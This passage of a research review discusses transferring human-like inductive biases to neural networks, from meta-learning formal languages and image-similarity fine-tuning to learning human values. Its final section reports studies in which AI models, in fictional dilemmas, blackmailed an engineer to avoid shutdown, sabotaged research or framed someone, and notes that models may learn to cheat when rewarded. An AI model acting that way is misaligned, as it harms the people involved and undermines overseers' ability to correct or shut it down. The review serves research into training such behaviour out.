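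To check that the intended bias had transferred to the network, McCoy and Griffiths removed one operation at a time from the Bayesian model and repeated the transfer. Without the operation for repetition, the network got worse at formal languages that need it. The effects on English were harder to predict. One operation lets a rule require two matching copies of a string, and McCoy and Griffiths had thought it led the network to predict repeated sentences, but removing it did not change this tendency. They concluded that the method reliably transfers a bias for the kind of data used in meta-learning, but has less predictable effects on other data. This is a serious limit for values, where the concern is how a model handles unfamiliar cases. The transfer also worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs.

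### A prior or a counter

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that meta-training taught the network useful mechanisms, such as a way of counting, rather than a preference for simple rules. They built 5,000 formal languages and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. Both groups then learned new languages equally well. Meta-training on a single language could help as much as using all 5,000, provided that the language required a mechanism like counting. One such language has strings like "abc" and "aabbcc", with equal numbers of each letter.

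If meta-learning had transferred a prior, a network meta-trained on one language should have been biased toward that language and failed on others. GRUs, whose bounded memory makes counting hard, did not benefit from the same meta-training. Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the networks for a counter, and they reassigned the symbols in every round, so even the single language varied somewhat. Still, their explanation also fits McCoy and Griffiths's check, because removing repetition from the meta-training languages removes both the preference for repetition and the training in handling it.

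*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data however long it learns, whereas meta-learning only sets the starting weights. In the example with one weight, networks that start at 0 and at 10 are within 0.01 of each other after ten steps. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 passes through the data for 10 strings and after 15 passes for 100 strings. Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes. The network's loss on new strings then rose while its loss on the training strings fell, most clearly for languages with many different valid strings.

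They also questioned the score used in the comparison with the Bayesian model. That score is based on only the 25 most frequent strings of a language. They tested one of the meta-trained networks on the language whose strings are n a's followed by n b's, which the Bayesian model learns perfectly. The table shows how far the network could count.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on frequent strings (1 is perfect) | Largest n for which the network ended the string correctly |
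|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The network never learned the general rule, even when it scored perfectly. But in the top row, a network that had seen no more than four a's could count to 51, which is impressive, so it clearly started with something useful for the task. The limit hardly depends on the amount of data, as one would expect if meta-learning had supplied an imprecise counter.

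A helpful starting point is also an inductive bias, so McCoy and Griffiths did change the network's bias. The critics are right that this bias differs from the Bayesian model's prior and that long training can gradually remove it. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* applied the same method to learning concepts from a few examples, a task closer to what learning values would require.

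Ordinary pretraining on formal languages is a simpler method that trains a network to predict formal strings, without testing how fast it learns a new language. Goodale and colleagues cite work by Papadimitriou and Jurafsky in which such pretraining, or even pretraining on music, helped networks learn natural language later, and suggest that it may also work by teaching mechanisms. McCoy and Griffiths tried pretraining in place of meta-learning, but it did not work well for their purpose.

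### Fitting image models to human similarity judgments

Researchers can try to extract a human bias from people's judgments when nobody can write it down. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this for image models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using an existing collection of judgments in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out.

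1. They adjusted the internal representations of a large image model, the "teacher", until it chose as people did and was unsure where people were unsure. It matched 61.7% of choices it had not seen. People disagree with each other, so the highest possible rate was about 67%.
2. They sorted a much larger set of pictures into clusters by the teacher's representations. The teacher then judged sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
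3. They fine-tuned other image models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The students learned from probabilities, which contain more information than bare choices. Suppose the teacher gives a lizard and a dog a similarity of 2, the lizard and a fern 1, and the dog and the fern 0. The probability that a pair is the most similar one is proportional to e raised to its similarity, so the three pairs get 67%, 24% and 9%. A student that swapped the first two similarities would have a loss of 0.42 on this example, and the loss would fall to zero as its probabilities approached the teacher's. Before fine-tuning, one of the models placed lizards near plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, it placed them near other animals.

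Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on new judgments from 473 people. For pictures from broadly different categories, the models' agreement with the majority rose from 36–57% to 66–69%, where guessing would give 33%. Individual people agreed with the majority only 62% of the time.

The student models also improved on tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out. When they learned categories from one labeled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and on photos chosen because they fool image models, where the largest gain was 9.5 percentage points. The comparison with one labeled picture is good evidence of a changed bias, because the models had the same examples to learn from before and after fine-tuning. The human judgments used for fine-tuning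 became part of the bias that the models brought to the next task.

The human judgments may not account for the whole gain, because the student models also learned from the teacher model's earlier training. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that people's judgments can vary between individuals and cultures, and that models should not copy human mistakes. Avoiding those mistakes is harder with values, because many moral questions have no answer that can be checked independently of what people think, the way the label on a photo of a lizard can.

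### Similarity judgments and human values

A learner that has feedback on some actions has to decide which of them a new action resembles. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether learners that judge similarity as people do also learn human values better. Their mathematical model has a teacher and a student who see the same scores for some actions but may judge similarity differently. In the simplest case, the student knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions and predicts the score of a third:

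predicted score = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here c is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and d is the similarity between the two known actions. Suppose a person scores stealing from a shopkeeper −3 and refusing to pay a taxi driver −2, where 0 is neutral. If c is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the predicted score for the new action is 0.6 × (−5) / 1.5 = −2.0.

| Student's view of similarity | Predicted score | Error |
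|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's (c = 0.6, d = 0.5) | −2.0 | 0 |
| Underrates the new action's similarity to the known ones (c = 0.2) | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Underrates the known actions' similarity to each other (d = 0.1) | −2.7 | 0.7 |

Wynn and colleagues predicted from the model that errors would grow as the student's similarity judgments differed more from the teacher's. They also predicted that misjudging how new actions relate to known ones would do more harm than misjudging how the known ones relate to each other.

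They first tested the general idea in more than 2,300 simulations, corrupting a learner's similarity judgments by varying amounts. With more corruption, the learner's average score fell and it took more immoral actions. Past a certain point, it did worse than a learner that ignored similarity. But the uncorrupted judgments came directly from the scores the learner had to discover, so a strong result was likely.

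For the test with human data, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". They had 200 people rate how similar the actions were, and another 200 rate them from 0 to 100, with 20 people for each of ten qualities. The choice task had two phases:

- In the learning phase, a simple program chose one of ten available actions at each of 1,000 steps and received roughly the score that people had given it. Only 25 of the 50 actions ever appeared.
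- In the generalization phase, the program chose among the other 25 actions and learned nothing further.

The program took its similarity judgments from one of 20 language models and could not change them. The correlation between a model's judgments and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so no model agreed very closely with people. The table shows how strongly a model's agreement with people correlated with the program's average score on the new actions. The last two columns measure agreement on only some pairs of actions.

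| Quality | All pairs | Pairs of known actions | Pairs of a known and a new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
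| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten qualities, more human-like similarity judgments correlated with better generalization. This human-likeness mattered most for pairs of one known and one new action, as the theory predicted. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty was the exception because how hard an action is depends too much on the individual. The correlations were weaker in the learning phase, ranging from 0.08 to 0.36.

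Most of the reported p-values are below 0.0001, but they overstate how certain these results are. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even at the 5% level, so the calculation must have counted repeated runs of the same model as separate observations. The results are also correlational. GPT-4's similarity judgments were the most human-like, but GPT-4 also differed from the weaker models in many other ways that could help.

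In one experiment that goes beyond correlation, Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's similarity judgments toward people's, and the program's performance improved for every model. This shows that human similarity judgments help this program, but perhaps partly because they already contain moral judgments. People may rate theft and fraud as similar because they consider both wrong. In a control experiment, the program had to learn the length of each description instead of a human value. During learning, it did better with similarity based on length than with human similarity (80 against 70). When it had to learn morality, it did far better with human similarity than with similarity based on length (80 against 44).

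The link was much weaker when language models chose the actions themselves. Wynn and colleagues gave nine models the actions and scores in a prompt. The correlation between how human-like a model's similarity judgments were and its average score was only 0.1, probably because nearly all the models did well. Even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral actions per run. The task was too easy to show whether more human-like representations would improve an assistant that can already predict most people's view of stealing.

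### Teaching an assistant reasons

Developers of deployed assistants have mostly worked with training data. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behavior out of older Claude models. Its main test averaged the rate of misaligned actions over three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

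| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without its final revision | 19% |

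In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or escaping oversight, and the assistant helped the user think it through. The assistant faced no dilemma of its own and took no actions. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior, where training on the test-like data did not reduce misbehavior.

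Refusals in dilemmas like the test fit both a broad rule about acting ethically and a narrow one, such as "don't blackmail anyone in this sort of story", just as some questions about the chuckling zebra fit both grammatical rules. Advice that explains why an option is wrong fits the broad rule better, so it is more useful for distinguishing between the two.

In the final revision, a Claude model compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it. The last row of the table shows that without this step, the advice did no better than plain refusals. The quality of the reasons therefore mattered more than how different the training conversations were from the test.

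Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expects of AI systems before it learns to be an assistant. They suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

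They therefore continued pretraining a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and then gave it generic chat training. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests of the stories alone, the comparison model had the same chat training but no stories. Because both models learned from the same later examples, a difference between them can show a changed bias. With constitution documents, the advantage also lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

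It is less clear that the new bias is human-like. Some of the stories showed characters who set boundaries and handled self-criticism well, in the hope that the model would generalize as a psychologically healthy person does. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked. They measured the models against a constitution rather than against people who had read the same stories. A constitution may be the better target for a developer, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model would extend its standards as people would. Emergent misalignment shows that training can also shift a model's character in ways nobody intended.

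The training also did not fully tie the model to the character in the documents. The model gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believes. They warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that the methods may work less well on more capable models. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.
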